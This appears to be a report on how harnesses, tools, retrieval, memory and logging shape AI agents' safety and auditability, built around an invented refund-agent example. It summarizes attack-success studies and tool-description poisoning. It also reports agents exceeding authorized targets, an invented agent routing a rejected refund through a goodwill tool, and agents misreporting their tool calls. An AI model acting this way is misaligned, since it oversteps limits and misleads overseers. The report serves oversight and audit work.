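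In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 coding tasks. For a given model, the share of solved tasks differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, which could be chance with so few tasks. The number of tokens (pieces of text the model processes) per solved task differed by a factor of about 40, perhaps partly because the harnesses count tokens differently. OpenHands-SDK was the only harness in which the models submitted plausible but wrong solutions, six times with one model and eight times with the other. Users of that harness have to check finished work more carefully, which they would not learn from the model's name.

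### Safety in different harnesses

Safety studies usually report an attack success rate, the share of runs in which an attack or a harmful request gets the agent to do something it shouldn't. *HarnessRisk* (2026) found that the same model's rate could differ more than fourfold between harnesses. GLM-5.2 was the safest model in the Nanobot harness, while MiniMax M3 was the safest in OpenClaw and Hermes.

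*Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared scientific agents with the same models running without a harness. In one combination, the harness DrugAgent raised compliance with harmful requests from 2 to 72 percent. Under an attack that adapts to the model's replies, GPT-5.5's compliance rate was 2 percent without a harness and between 38 and 60 percent with one. Other effects were mixed, including a 20-point reduction with the harness CACTUS. Testing the model alone can therefore give a badly wrong estimate of the agent's safety, usually one that is too high.

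However, the model can matter more than the harness. In *ActBench* (2026), changing only the model altered the attack success rate by 84.3 percent, while a measure of usefulness on harmless tasks changed by just 0.071. Changing the harness had a smaller effect, but that comparison used only one model, and attacks on it succeeded in at least 73.7 percent of runs in every harness. The harnesses therefore can't have differed by more than 26.3 points, and a less vulnerable model would have left more room for a difference. *V³AST-Bench* (2026) supports this explanation, since stronger models were more likely than weaker models to cause harm in one harness but not in another on the same task.

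*V³AST-Bench* also shows that an agent's ability is a poor predictor of its safety. In OpenAI's Codex harness, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed 97.2 percent of the benchmark's ability tests, but their attack success rates differed by 39.3 percentage points.

A new model can also improve behavior. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorized target when a task is hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and Astra did so in none. If the result holds outside OpenAI's own test, the model's version is well worth disclosing.

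The model and the harness seem to affect safety in different ways. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) gave agents risky third-party add-ons. The model mainly determined whether an agent recognized the risk and found a safer way to do the task, while the harness determined whether the agent could explicitly stop the workflow.

### Four designs for a reporting agent

In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) tested whether an agent's architecture affects how transparent its work is. They compared four designs, using the same model (Claude Sonnet 4), tools and 50 journalism tasks for each. The first design handled each task as a single workflow. The LangChain design followed a fixed chain of stages, the CrewAI design divided the work among a researcher, a writer and an editor, and the AutoGPT design repeated its work until it judged the result satisfactory.

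Architecture explained only about 4 percent of the variance in overall transparency scores, which averaged between 0.450 and 0.491. But the overall score is a weighted average of four parts, and large differences in those parts cancel out:

| Design | Naming sources | Showing reasoning | Admitting uncertainty | Explaining the method | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single workflow | 0.340 | 0.282 | 0.388 | 0.945 | 0.486 |
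| Fixed chain | 0.831 | 0.200 | 0.284 | 0.500 | 0.481 |
| Team of agents | 0.825 | 0.176 | 0.312 | 0.383 | 0.450 |
| Repeated revision | 0.531 | 0.148 | 0.272 | 0.962 | 0.491 |

The chain or the team is better for a reader who wants a list of sources, while one of the other two is better for an auditor who wants to know how the agent worked. Architecture can therefore matter for transparency despite the 4 percent figure.

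Only the single workflow recorded which sources the agent consulted. The agent consulted an average of 15.0 sources per task and cited 4.2 of them. The other three designs used ready-made search components that did not log this, so the researchers could count only the citations. Each design did each task once, so the study can't separate the effect of a design from the variation between repeated runs.

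### System prompts and tool descriptions

Experiments that change only a few words of a system prompt are harder to find than comparisons of whole harnesses. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested six models on largely the same questions, both directly and through three harnesses. Each harness had its own internal prompts, so any effect can only be attributed to the harness and its prompts together. The paper cites earlier work in which system prompts affected agents' behaviour as much as the model did.

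Zhang and colleagues list several results from companies. With the same model, a new prompt and additional checks and control code raised a coding agent's score from 52.8 to 66.5 percent. The prompt's share of this 13.7-point gain is again unknown. The web company Vercel cut an agent's tools from 15 to two, and the agent's success rate rose from 80 to 100 percent. Adding one search tool to several coding agents raised their scores by only 2.1 to 2.2 points, but this changed the ranking of two models. The companies were reporting on their own systems or products, and they measured success rather than safety.

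The evidence on tool descriptions is better. Hao and Tan ran 2,579 tests with four models on their email, document and cryptocurrency servers. When an attacker had altered a tool's description or parameter schema, 22.6 percent of the runs ended in a leak or an unauthorized action. Hao and Tan counted a run only if the trace connected the altered text to the harm. The figure applies to hostile wording, not to ordinary edits such as the payment company's.

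Hao and Tan relied on traces because an agent's own account of its run can omit or misname the tools it called. They don't report how often this happens.

With an accurate description, the shop would at least know what a tool can do, but MCP doesn't require one. Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, points out that MCP servers declare the form of their inputs and outputs but not the powers they need. A server described as searching files could also run arbitrary commands, and the protocol cannot detect this. The same weakness affects skills, add-ons that give an agent instructions or code for a particular job.

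Bhardwaj cites two large scans of skills. One found at least one security vulnerability in 26.1 percent of 42,447 skills, and the other confirmed 157 of 98,380 as malicious, or about 0.16 percent. Neither figure measures how often skills behave differently from what they declare, because a skill can be insecure while doing exactly what it declares, and a harmless skill can do more than it declares. Bhardwaj's own detection tool raised no false alarms on 540 test skills, and its reported score implies that it caught 250 of the 270 malicious ones. But he made half the test set malicious, so the test doesn't show how common malicious skills are.

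### Two harmless changes that cause harm together

An experiment that changes one component at a time can miss a problem that appears only when two components change. In this invented example, the payment company has fixed its server, and the refund tool now rejects returns after 30 days. Then, in the same week, the AI company releases a new model that more often tries another tool when a call fails, and the payment company adds a "goodwill" tool for small apology payments, which doesn't check dates. The table shows how many times the agent wrongly pays out across 1,000 late returns.

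| | Refund tool only | Refund and goodwill tools |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 1% |
| New model | 1% | 18% |

(The 1 percent are orders with a wrong date in the shop's database.)

When the refund tool rejects a return, the old model tells the customer and stops, whether or not it has the goodwill tool. The new model looks for another way to pay. It finds none if it has only the refund tool, but if it also has the goodwill tool, it pays the refund as goodwill.

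Neither change has an effect on its own, so if their effects added up, the last cell would be 1 percent. The interaction is the difference between that prediction and the result, or 18 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 17 points. Neither company would see an increase if the AI company tested its model only with the old tools and the payment company tested its tool only with the old model.

The number of tests needed to cover every combination grows quickly. Five components with two versions each have 32 combinations, while changing one component at a time takes only six tests. The shop could test only the exact combination it is about to use, but that would reveal the 18 percent without showing the reason for it.

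The published experiments also show interactions, though less extreme ones. In *HarnessRisk*, for example, which model is safest depends on the harness, so adding a score for the model to a score for the harness doesn't give the safety of the pair.

### Which part was at fault

In the invented example, the new model has no effect with the old tools and a 17-point effect with the new ones, so it makes little sense to ask how many of the 17 points the model caused. If a team installs the model on Monday and the tool on Tuesday, the wrong payments begin on Tuesday and people will blame the tool. If the team installs them in the opposite order, people will blame the model. Averaging over the two orders gives 8.5 points each, which might be a fair way to divide the responsibility, but neither change alone would cause 8.5 points of harm.

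A successful repair doesn't prove which component was at fault either. The shop could try to stop the payments by adding a sentence to the system prompt, adding a date check to the goodwill tool or returning to the old model, and any of these might work.

Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAudit*, are more optimistic. Their program reads the complete trace of a run, scores ten aspects such as planning, memory and tool choice, and names the primary and secondary causes of any failure. They tested it with five models on nine tasks in simulated environments, where the program had the correct plan and tool results, which an investigator usually doesn't have. One of the five models tested also judged the traces.

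For the wrong goodwill payments, such a program would probably report a bad choice of tool. That report would be correct and useful because it identifies the step where the run went wrong, but it wouldn't show that the choice became common only after two companies had each changed something.

Permissions limit the damage even when nobody can tell how much each component contributed to it. Bhardwaj proves that, in an environment that enforces declared permissions, a skill can't gain more authority than those permissions give it, directly or through other components. The proof doesn't depend on how the model behaves. If the payment company's server capped goodwill payments at 20 euros per order, the 170 additional wrong payments would cost at most 3,400 euros, compared with 81,600 euros at 480 euros each.

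The limit only works if someone enforces it outside the model, and it doesn't prevent misuse below the limit, such as the original refund of 480 euros when the agent's limit was 500. Permissions can also be risky in combination, as when one email tool can read protected messages and another can send them out. The shop therefore has to limit combinations of tools, which requires knowing all the tools the agent has.

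### Closed products

The coding comparisons rely heavily on open harnesses, because researchers can install them, connect different models and read the code. Vats and Golev warn that their results may not carry over to closed commercial products. Most products in the 2025 AI Agent Index have fully closed harnesses. Coding tasks are also unrepresentative of other agent work, because a coding benchmark has tests that show whether a solution works, while a customer-service agent often has to interpret a policy.

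An outsider can't put another model into a closed product or restore last month's tool description. They can repeat the same requests before and after an update, as the shop's morning tests do, but this doesn't separate the effects of components that changed at the same time. The shop's auditor could ask the vendor to run all four combinations of model and tools in a test copy and hand over the traces. Customers and independent researchers usually have no contract that allows this.

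## What retrieval and memory hide

A record of the refund agent's configuration doesn't include the passages its search returns or the notes its harness loads, because the system selects both again at every step. The system makes a series of small choices to pick two passages out of thousands, and it doesn't record most of them unless someone has set it up to do so.

### Eight steps from document to answer

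| Step | What happens | What an outsider usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Staff or suppliers add, edit and remove documents | Which versions were there at the time of the run |
| Splitting | Software cuts the documents into passages | Where the cuts fall, and which heading or date a passage lost |
| Index | Software converts each passage into numbers that a search can compare quickly | Whether the index is complete and up to date |
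| Query | The model or the harness writes the search text | The exact wording, above all in automatic retrieval |
| Ranking | The search scores passages by their similarity to the query | The scores, and any extra rules that adjust them |
| Cut-off | The search keeps the best few passages | What narrowly missed |
| Insertion | The harness places the passages in the model's input | Their order, and whether the harness shortened them |
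| Use | The model produces a reply or a tool call | Whether a passage made any difference |

Splitting a document into passages can separate a text from the words that give it force. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from the Brazilian constitution. One sub-item of Article 150 mentions "religious entities and temples of any cult", but the rule that governments may not tax them comes from the article's opening clause and an item in between. A passage with only the sub-item is authentic but doesn't mention taxes. The same could happen to the shop's old returns policy if "valid until the end of 2025" is on its first page and the sixty-day rule is on its third. A search that returns only the third page would give the model the sixty-day rule without its expiry date.

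A component list can name the database correctly without showing that its index is failing, which can happen even when the software works as documented. In *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026) describe a search over past incident reports that sometimes returned between zero and three results for queries that should have matched dozens. The collection was so small that the results depended on the random seed used to build the index, and rebuilding it gave different results for the same query. The team noticed the problem only because runs that should have been alike varied too much, and then switched to another type of index.

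A query may not contain enough information to identify the right document. *LayerRAG-Bench* (Shams, 2026) uses a test collection of invented company policies. One question appears, word for word, in both the returns and the legal department's tasks, with different correct answers, and the search ranked the right document first for only one of the two. With a ranking rule that favours documents currently in force, the required document came first for 89.6 percent of questions, compared with 48.3 percent without it. Someone who knew only the name of the search method would not know whether the system had such a rule.

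### An added note and a different decision

Suppose the refund agent's automatic search keeps the two highest-scoring passages, and a customer asks to return a coffee machine she bought 45 days ago. The scores in this example are invented.

| Rank | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old policy, 60 days (0.82) | Old policy, 60 days (0.82) |
| 2 | New policy, 30 days (0.81) | Note on cleaning returned coffee machines (0.815) |
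| 3 | Delivery times (0.74) | New policy, 30 days (0.81) |

On Monday the model receives both policies. The new one states that it replaces the sixty-day rule, so the agent refuses the refund. On Tuesday an employee adds a note asking customers to rinse coffee machines before returning them. The note doesn't mention deadlines, but it resembles the customer's question slightly more than the new policy does. The new policy drops to third place in the retrieval results, so the model receives the sixty-day rule without it, and the agent pays the refund.

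The component list is the same on both days. The model, prompt, tools, search software and cut-off have not changed, and neither policy file has a new hash. The list's entry for document sources ("Returns policy; trusted; only staff can edit it") is still true, because a member of staff wrote the note. A hash of the entire collection would have changed, but it would also change whenever someone corrected a typo.

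Such narrow margins are likely whenever a collection holds two versions of a document. De Martim points out that successive versions of a legal provision share most of their words, so a similarity search scores them almost equally and has no principled way to choose between them. The scores 0.82 and 0.81 measure only how closely each passage resembles the question, so they don't indicate which policy applies.

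Even a full copy of the model's input could mislead an investigator here. It would contain the old policy and the cleaning note but not the new policy, suggesting that nobody had added it to the collection. Only a record of the passages below the cut-off would show the new policy in third place. The shop could then remove the old policy or raise the cut-off to three, though another note about coffee machines could push the new policy below the cut-off again.

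### Fetched, supporting or decisive

Many agents add citations to their replies. A reader who sees "according to the returns policy" will probably assume that the system fetched that document, that the document supports the statement, and that the agent made the statement because of it. Each of these can be true without the next. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, made all three conditions part of their definition of a faithful citation. ("RAG" is short for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers with the help of retrieved text.)

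"Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions" focuses mainly on "post-rationalization", in which a model answers from what it learned in training and then cites a document that happens to match. If a model says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so, the reply looks the same whether the model relied on the document or already knew the answer. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 percent of citations were unfaithful, meaning that the model had not relied on the cited document.

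Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control the original lacked. A model answered a question from five passages and cited one for each sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a retrieved passage it had not cited and ran the model again. In one case, a model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article on Ledger. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the Ledger article was still available.

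The citation moved in this way for 14.0, 9.1 and 14.8 percent of statements on three Wikipedia-based question sets, and for 2.9 percent on a set based on web texts. Three search agents trained from the same model, with rewards for correct answers, did no better. The study would probably have detected a difference of seven points or more.

A raw rate can be meaningless without the control. In another version of the test, the model cited the altered passage 79 to 90 percent of the time. Without the added words, it cited the same passage 100 percent of the time, because the test had selected passages that the answer already cited elsewhere.

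These figures come from models with seven billion parameters, far smaller than those behind most commercial agents, and the test detects only one kind of unfaithful citation. A model that answered from its training data who played the Joker, and cited the Ledger article without using it, would pass if its citation stayed in place. The true share of unfaithful citations could therefore be higher than the test measures. According to *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), the causal influence of cited documents is usually assumed without verification.

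The terms used in evaluation tools add to the confusion. *LLM-FACETS* (Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a common "faithfulness" score, calculated by splitting a reply into claims and checking each against the retrieved text. A vendor that advertises 95 percent on this score has shown that the retrieved text supports most of the claims, but not that the text influenced them.

The problem is worse for the refund agent because a payment carries no citation. The agent might cite a policy in its message to the customer, but its tool call contains only the order number and the amount. Even rerunning the agent repeatedly without a suspicious passage can fail to show what caused the payment if the collection contains duplicates. If the old policy and a help page both allow refunds within sixty days, removing only one changes nothing, so each looks harmless. The shop would have to remove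 both at once to see their effect.

### Wrong answers with good sources

Shams's benchmark tests what happens when one layer of a retrieval system fails. It has 240 questions on 80 policies, each with a current and a superseded version. Nine models answered the questions under normal conditions and with each of eight faults, such as an outdated index, a changed data format or another user's session data. Every combination ran with and without a program that repairs data formats, for 38,880 results.

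| Condition | Correct without repair | Correct with repair | Supported by a retrieved document but wrong (without repair) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 90.6% | 91.4% | 1.2% |
| Changed data format | 0% | 91.3% | 0% |
| Incomplete tool result | 31.4% | 30.8% | 1.4% |
| Outdated index | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Data from the wrong session | 0% | 0% | 77.6% |

The repair program fixed only the fault it was designed for. This matters to a buyer because a vendor could truthfully advertise a large gain in reliability from a program that does nothing about outdated documents. Some of the zeros in the benchmark also reflect its strict scoring. For instance, when the system had denied access to the evidence, the safest response was to decline, but the main score counts declining as a failure.

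The last column shows which faults an automatic check for supporting text would miss. With data from the wrong session, more than three quarters of the results were wrong answers that cited a document the search had returned. In one example, the correct period was 45 days, but the model answered 30 because the other session's text gave that figure. The refund agent could similarly cite a retrieved document while giving a customer an answer about somebody else's order.

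The paper's abstract groups outdated evidence with wrong-session evidence as a source of such errors, but only 15 of 2,160 results with an outdated index fit that description. In Shams's example, the model produced no usable answer when the current policy was missing. The benchmark's policies include their status and year, which may have helped the model avoid these errors. If the splitting step removes the date from a shop's old policy, the model could give a confident wrong answer.

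In a smaller test, Shams added controls that let an agent decline or retry when the evidence looked unsafe. The share of cases that ended safely rose from 50 to 100 percent, while the number of correct answers went from 25 to 24 out of 72. The test used only one model and eight tasks, so the 100 percent rate may not hold in real use.

### Similarity and authority

De Martim, who works at Brazil's Federal Senate, argues that a legal search must find a provision's wording and also establish which version was in force on the relevant date and which official acts put it in force. If someone asks whether Brazil's constitution included a right to housing in 1999, a similarity search will find an excellent match in the current text of Article 6, which lists housing among the social rights. But the correct answer is no, because an amendment added housing in 2000.

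Courts can change how a clause applies even when its text stays the same. The constitution's clause on the presumption of innocence has had the same wording since 1988. In 1991 a ruling held that the clause did not prevent imprisonment after a conviction by a second court. Later rulings reversed this in 2009, restored it in 2016 and reversed it again in 2019. A search that returns the clause with a similarity score of 0.95 does not show any of these rulings. De Martim calls this "causal opacity", meaning that a reader can't trace a result back to the acts that gave it legal force.

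He proposes using explicit rules over a structured record of laws and amendments to determine version, position and authority, and language models to handle the wording of questions and answers. His argument is theoretical, and he doesn't compare systems experimentally. Shams's results support using rules for versions, since a rule that favoured current documents nearly doubled the share of questions for which the right document came first. But they also show that explicit rules can fail when the labels they rely on are wrong. When the search filtered documents by department label, the right one came first 95.4 percent of the time, but it never did when the labels were corrupted.

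Someone also has to maintain a structured record. That is realistic for a parliament, which already publishes its amendments with dates and numbers. But a shop may have a returns policy, three help pages and a manager's email, and nothing that states which one prevails. Its search can't show which document overrides the others if nobody has written that down. Requiring every document to have an owner, a start date and an end date before it enters the collection would at least make the gap visible.

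### Evidence that the agent has to fetch

A harness can put a long result directly into the model's input or save it to a file for the agent to open. Both methods make the same information available, but a component list would rarely show which one the harness uses. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this choice with a chemistry simulator and 158 multiple-choice questions.

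GPT-5.1 lost 11.3 points of accuracy and GPT-5.2 lost 7.9 when the report was in a file and the input held only a table of contents. The GPT-5.2 difference could have been chance, so the researchers also froze runs of GPT-5.2 after the first successful simulation and continued each one twice, once with the report in the input and once with it in a file. With the simulation held identical, accuracy fell from 71.2 to 61.8 percent when the agent had to fetch the report. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no detectable net loss.

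The traces showed why. In 42 to 60 percent of runs, depending on the model, the three GPT models never opened the report. They answered instead from a second file that they had asked the simulator to write, which held the same values with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's own file gave 2.75065. The agent cut off the extra digits and chose 2.750, which was wrong.

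Telling agents to round correctly didn't help. Telling them that the report was the authoritative source reduced skipping of the report to below 2 percent, and agents that had seen the correct value then answered correctly about 99 percent of the time. This instruction also raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by about eight points. GPT-5.4 had been skipping the report in 42 percent of runs with no net loss, so nobody looking only at its score would have noticed.

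This mistake hurt accuracy more than it usually would, because the wrong options often differed from the right one only in the last digit. The researchers also did not test whether the models would behave differently with explicit reasoning switched on. The method is the useful part for an auditor. Because the agents opened files through tool calls, the trace showed which file each answer came from, and the researchers could rerun all 11,007 simulator calls to check what the agents had computed. If the shop's harness saved order histories to files, its tool log would also show whether the agent had opened the history or relied on its own summary.

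### How an assistant writes memories

Memory adds stages that document search doesn't have. The system selects what to save, may later merge or discard entries (consolidation), retrieves some of them in new sessions, and should delete them on request. An outsider typically sees at most a list of current entries.

The best outside evidence on how systems write memories comes from users' data. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) used data exports that ChatGPT users had requested under the GDPR and donated to research. ChatGPT stores memories through an internal tool called "bio". Calls to this tool appear in the exported conversations, and the researchers used them to identify 2,050 memory entries. Each entry appears next to the messages that led to it, so its origin is traceable.

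*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses exported ChatGPT logs to examine whether users had asked for their memories to be saved. It checks the user's message just before each memory update for phrases such as "remember this" in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for small typos. If nothing matches, ChatGPT probably stored the information without being asked. The method could misclassify an unusually worded request, but a list of saved memories alone doesn't show whether the user asked for them.

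An exported entry shows that the system stored something and when. It doesn't show which later replies the entry influenced.

### A consolidation step that never ran

In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited the memory of Lita, a companion agent that they had built and that nine colleagues used for about a month. Lita had three layers of long-lived memory: facts about each user, observations about each user's habits, and first-person notes on how Lita was changing. In the second and third layers, a new entry that matched an old one was supposed to raise the old entry's confidence score, which started at 0.3.

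| Layer | Entries written | Entries kept | Did accumulation work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 253 | 253 | Yes |
| Observations about users | 402 | 106 | No |
| Notes about itself | 184 | 50 | No |

The confidence scores never changed because the matching test could not succeed. It split each entry into words at the spaces and required three words in common, but the entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the test treated each entry as a single word. The design also included a weekly consolidation step and a routine for removing weak entries, but the running code never called either.

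These faults changed what the model received. Because every entry had the same confidence, a full store discarded its oldest entries first, regardless of their importance. Only 12 of the most talkative participant's 61 observations remained, compared with 10 of 15 for the least talkative.

The participants had no way of noticing that the store behind Lita's understanding of their interests had discarded almost three quarters of its observations. They could ask Lita to list what it remembered, but the list showed only the current contents. On average, they rated its understanding of their interests at 50 percent of the scale despite this loss. They rated its memory of past conversations at 67 percent, which is consistent with that layer having worked.

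Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check a companion's claims about itself when the evidence is in its behaviour or in their own experience. One claim was that Lita is sensitive to sound, and words about sound appeared in 18.2 percent of the messages it initiated, compared with 3.5 percent of participants' messages. Another was that conversations had changed it, but only one of nine participants agreed. When a claim concerns how the system works internally, users notice individual successes and failures of recall but can't tell whether the system reinforces or discards what it learned. The audit can't determine how much good recall inflated the other ratings, because the questionnaires were anonymous and nobody could link them to the logs.

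The effect a working version would have had is also uncertain. A replay that used a language model as judge suggested that about a quarter of the agent's notes about itself would have merged with earlier ones. But two people who judged a sample of the same pairs agreed on which notes were redundant only slightly more than expected by chance.

Lita's designers could have described all three layers in good faith, in a component list or on Mozilla's card for memory systems, without noticing the fault. Only the write logs and source code revealed it, and customers normally have neither. Ikeda and Ishikawa recommend that developers routinely report how many entries a system writes, merges and keeps, along with its final confidence scores. A vendor could publish these figures without exposing any customer's notes.

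When consolidation does run, it can combine true notes into a claim that neither supports. The refund agent might hold two true notes, "customer asked for an extension" and "staff confirmed the customer's new address". A careless merge could produce "staff confirmed the customer's extension". No conversation contains that statement, so an auditor who searched the transcripts for its source would find nothing. To make the error traceable, the merged note would need links to both original notes, and the system would have to keep those notes.

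### What remains after deletion

*FORGETMENOT* (2026) audits five commercial agents to test whether they still reveal personal information after a user deletes it. The researchers give each agent information about invented people, then remove stored data in stages. In the last stage, they delete both the chat history and the saved memories, wait 48 hours, and question the agent again in general and specific terms. They repeat each experiment three times.

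If the agent repeats a deleted detail that it could not have guessed, such a test proves that deletion failed. Passing the test doesn't prove that deletion succeeded, because the information might remain in a backup, in a store that the questions didn't reach, or in merged notes. If the coffee machine's owner had the note about her request deleted, the false note about a confirmed extension could survive because it is a separate entry.

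### Old facts and past cases

A memory store often contains both an old fact and its correction. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model uses the correction when it has both. Each question came with four numbered statements, and the instructions said that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. One version included the latest fact and three unrelated statements, and the other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated fact.

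Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (14 billion) both answered all 74 questions correctly when the outdated fact was left out. When it was included, accuracy fell to 44.6 percent for Qwen2.5 and 87.8 percent for Qwen3, and all 50 wrong answers repeated the outdated fact. In a separate test with Qwen2.5, raising the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens lowered accuracy from 45 to 32 percent, even though the input always included the newest statement.

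So on Monday, with both policies in its input, the refund agent could have followed the old one anyway. The experiment may exaggerate that risk because its updates contradict common knowledge, for example by making Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*. The outdated answer is often the one the model learned in training, whereas a model has no such prior knowledge of one shop's returns policy. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. They also tested only two fairly small models from one family. Their suggestion to mark superseded facts as inactive before they reach the model makes sense whatever the exact size of the effect.

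A retrieved memory can also be correct but make no difference. Odmark and colleagues tested this on an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many computers. Before the agent's first action, the harness adds reports on similar past incidents to the agent's input. An earlier analysis of real incidents had found a 19 percent improvement when relevant reports were available. But relevant reports exist mainly for familiar problems, and the agent would probably have done better on those even without the reports.

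The team deliberately introduced the same faults with retrieval on and off, 20 times each. On a scale from 0 to 100, retrieval raised the score by a statistically significant 5.8 points for one of the three types of fault. The differences for the other two, a gain of 9.1 points and a loss of 3.2, could have been chance, as could the overall gain of 3.9. Small samples had been badly misleading. For the fault with the 9.1-point gain, three runs had suggested a gain of 17 points, but a later result based on 40 runs showed a loss of 3.1.

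The team used a program to check whether the agent's actions included those in a past report, rather than relying on the agent's own account of whether it had used the report. This is better evidence, but an agent might take the same obvious steps without any report. As with citations, only a comparison of results with and without the material can show an effect.

### A separate record for each retrieval

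Checking only the model's tool calls misses automatic retrieval, so the harness has to log every retrieval as a separate event. OpenTelemetry's conventions define separate records for retrieval and memory operations (Leong, 2026, *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*), and ready-made recording is available for common retrieval software.

For the refund on Tuesday, a useful record might contain the following (the fields are an illustration and not OpenTelemetry's own names):

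```
started by    harness, without a tool call
query         "return coffee machine bought 45 days ago"
collection    shop documents, as of Tuesday 09:10
settings      top 2 by similarity, no date filter

1   0.820   old returns policy, page 3     inserted
2   0.815   note on cleaning               inserted
3   0.810   new returns policy, page 1     left out

memory        note 17, written in session 4402   inserted
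```

Recording the third result takes one more line of storage, and that line explains the case. The settings show that the search had no rule to prefer current documents. The memory entry points to the session that produced the note.

The record shows only whether the system fetched a passage. To judge whether the old policy supports the payment, somebody has to read Tuesday's version of page 3, so the shop needs to keep earlier versions of its documents. It would also struggle to repeat the run without them. Somebody would have to run experiments to find out whether the passage caused the payment, and check records outside the agent to find out whether the policy was in force.

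### Who answers for an unidentified source

With this record, the shop knows whom to ask. The person responsible for returns can explain why the old policy was still in the collection in September, and the vendor can explain why its search keeps only two passages and ignores dates. They may disagree about who should pay the 480 euros, but both would be referring to the same document.

Without the record, the shop can't ask either question. It could ask everyone who edits the collection whether they made a mistake, and the employee who wrote the cleaning note would truthfully say no. The shop will probably bear the loss, because the customer deals with the shop and the shop can't show that the vendor's settings contributed. The vendor then has little reason to change those settings, and the same thing can happen to its other customers.

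A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses is in a weaker position. She can dispute the rule the agent applied if she knows which one it was, for instance by showing that it expired before her purchase. De Martim notes that Brazilian courts must give reasons for their decisions so that others can reconstruct the authority behind them, and that decisions without reasons are void. A shop has no such duty for every refund, but it can't offer a meaningful appeal if its own staff don't know what the agent relied on.

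False memories also make responsibility harder to assign, because the agent wrote the note and a program can't be held responsible. Responsibility has to fall on the people who let its unreviewed notes influence payments. They can accept it only if they know what their system does. Before the audit, Lita's developers would have said in good faith that it consolidates its memories every week.

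## Recording a run and reproducing it

A retrieval record shows which documents the agent had when it paid Tuesday's 480-euro refund. A dispute over the refund may depend on other facts, such as whether an employee approved the payment and whether anyone has changed the record since. Nian and colleagues set out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. To find out whether the agent would pay again, somebody also has to reproduce the run.

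### Five conditions for an audit

Nian and colleagues define an audit verdict as having five parts: the action, its context, whether it complied with a stated rule, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part depends on one condition, and the right-hand column gives an invented record of the refund that fails to meet that condition.

| Condition | Auditor's question | A record that fails |
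|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | The log lists a refund but not the amount or the account |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what context? | The log omits a first attempt that the payment server rejected |
| Decidable policies | Did the rules allow it? | The log has no field for approvals |
| Attributable responsibility | Who was responsible? | The log names the agent but not the person who edited the policy |
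| Intact evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | The vendor can change entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues measure most of these conditions in two ways, because a record can exist and still be useless. A log that lists every refund but omits the amounts and accounts covers 100 percent of the actions, but an auditor can't reconstruct any of them. Similarly, two logs might each miss one of the ten phases in a run, but the missing phase might contain one step in one case and a thousand in the other.

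An agent counts as auditable if every measure reaches its threshold, and each deployment has its own thresholds. Nian and colleagues give no guidance on choosing them, so a vendor could call its agent auditable by setting low ones. They also don't formally prove that five conditions are enough.

### A rule that nobody can check

Suppose the shop adopts the rule that refunds above 200 euros need approval from an employee. Its log has four fields for each refund.

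```
rule needs     amount, approval
log contains   time, order number, amount, account
missing        approval   →   undecidable
```

Nian and colleagues prove that a rule is undecidable from a record if a field the rule requires is missing from every entry that could bear on it. "Undecidable" has a stricter meaning in mathematics, but here it means only that the record can't settle whether the rule was followed. The proof is short because they define a rule as decidable only if the record contains all the fields it requires. So even if the shop logged a million refunds in this format, an auditor couldn't tell whether any refund above 200 euros complied.

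The definition is too strict for small refunds. A 150-euro payment complies whether or not anyone approved it, so the amount alone is enough to show that it complies.

Logging approvals only when they happen would solve just part of the problem, because a missing entry for the 480-euro refund could mean either that nobody approved it or that the approval screen failed to write to the log. The code that makes the payment should therefore write "approval: none" when it has no approval. A manager's email could also settle the question, but only because it would be a record of the approval outside the log.

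The result covers rules that a program can check. A rule such as "do not reveal anything that could identify the customer" requires judgement about the text, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem.

### Evidence from three tools

Nian and colleagues support their argument with results from three tools that members of their own group built. The first, Agent Audit, scans source code for security flaws without running it. In six open-source projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent, it reported 617 findings and rated 269 of them critical. About 64 percent concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model.

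These are security findings, so they are only indirect evidence about auditability. There could also be far fewer real flaws than findings. When a later version of the tool scanned another project, OpenClaw, it produced 680 findings and automatically classified 615 of them as probable false alarms, mostly because they reflected how OpenClaw deliberately handles extensions. For the six projects, only 134 findings were in the highest confidence tier.

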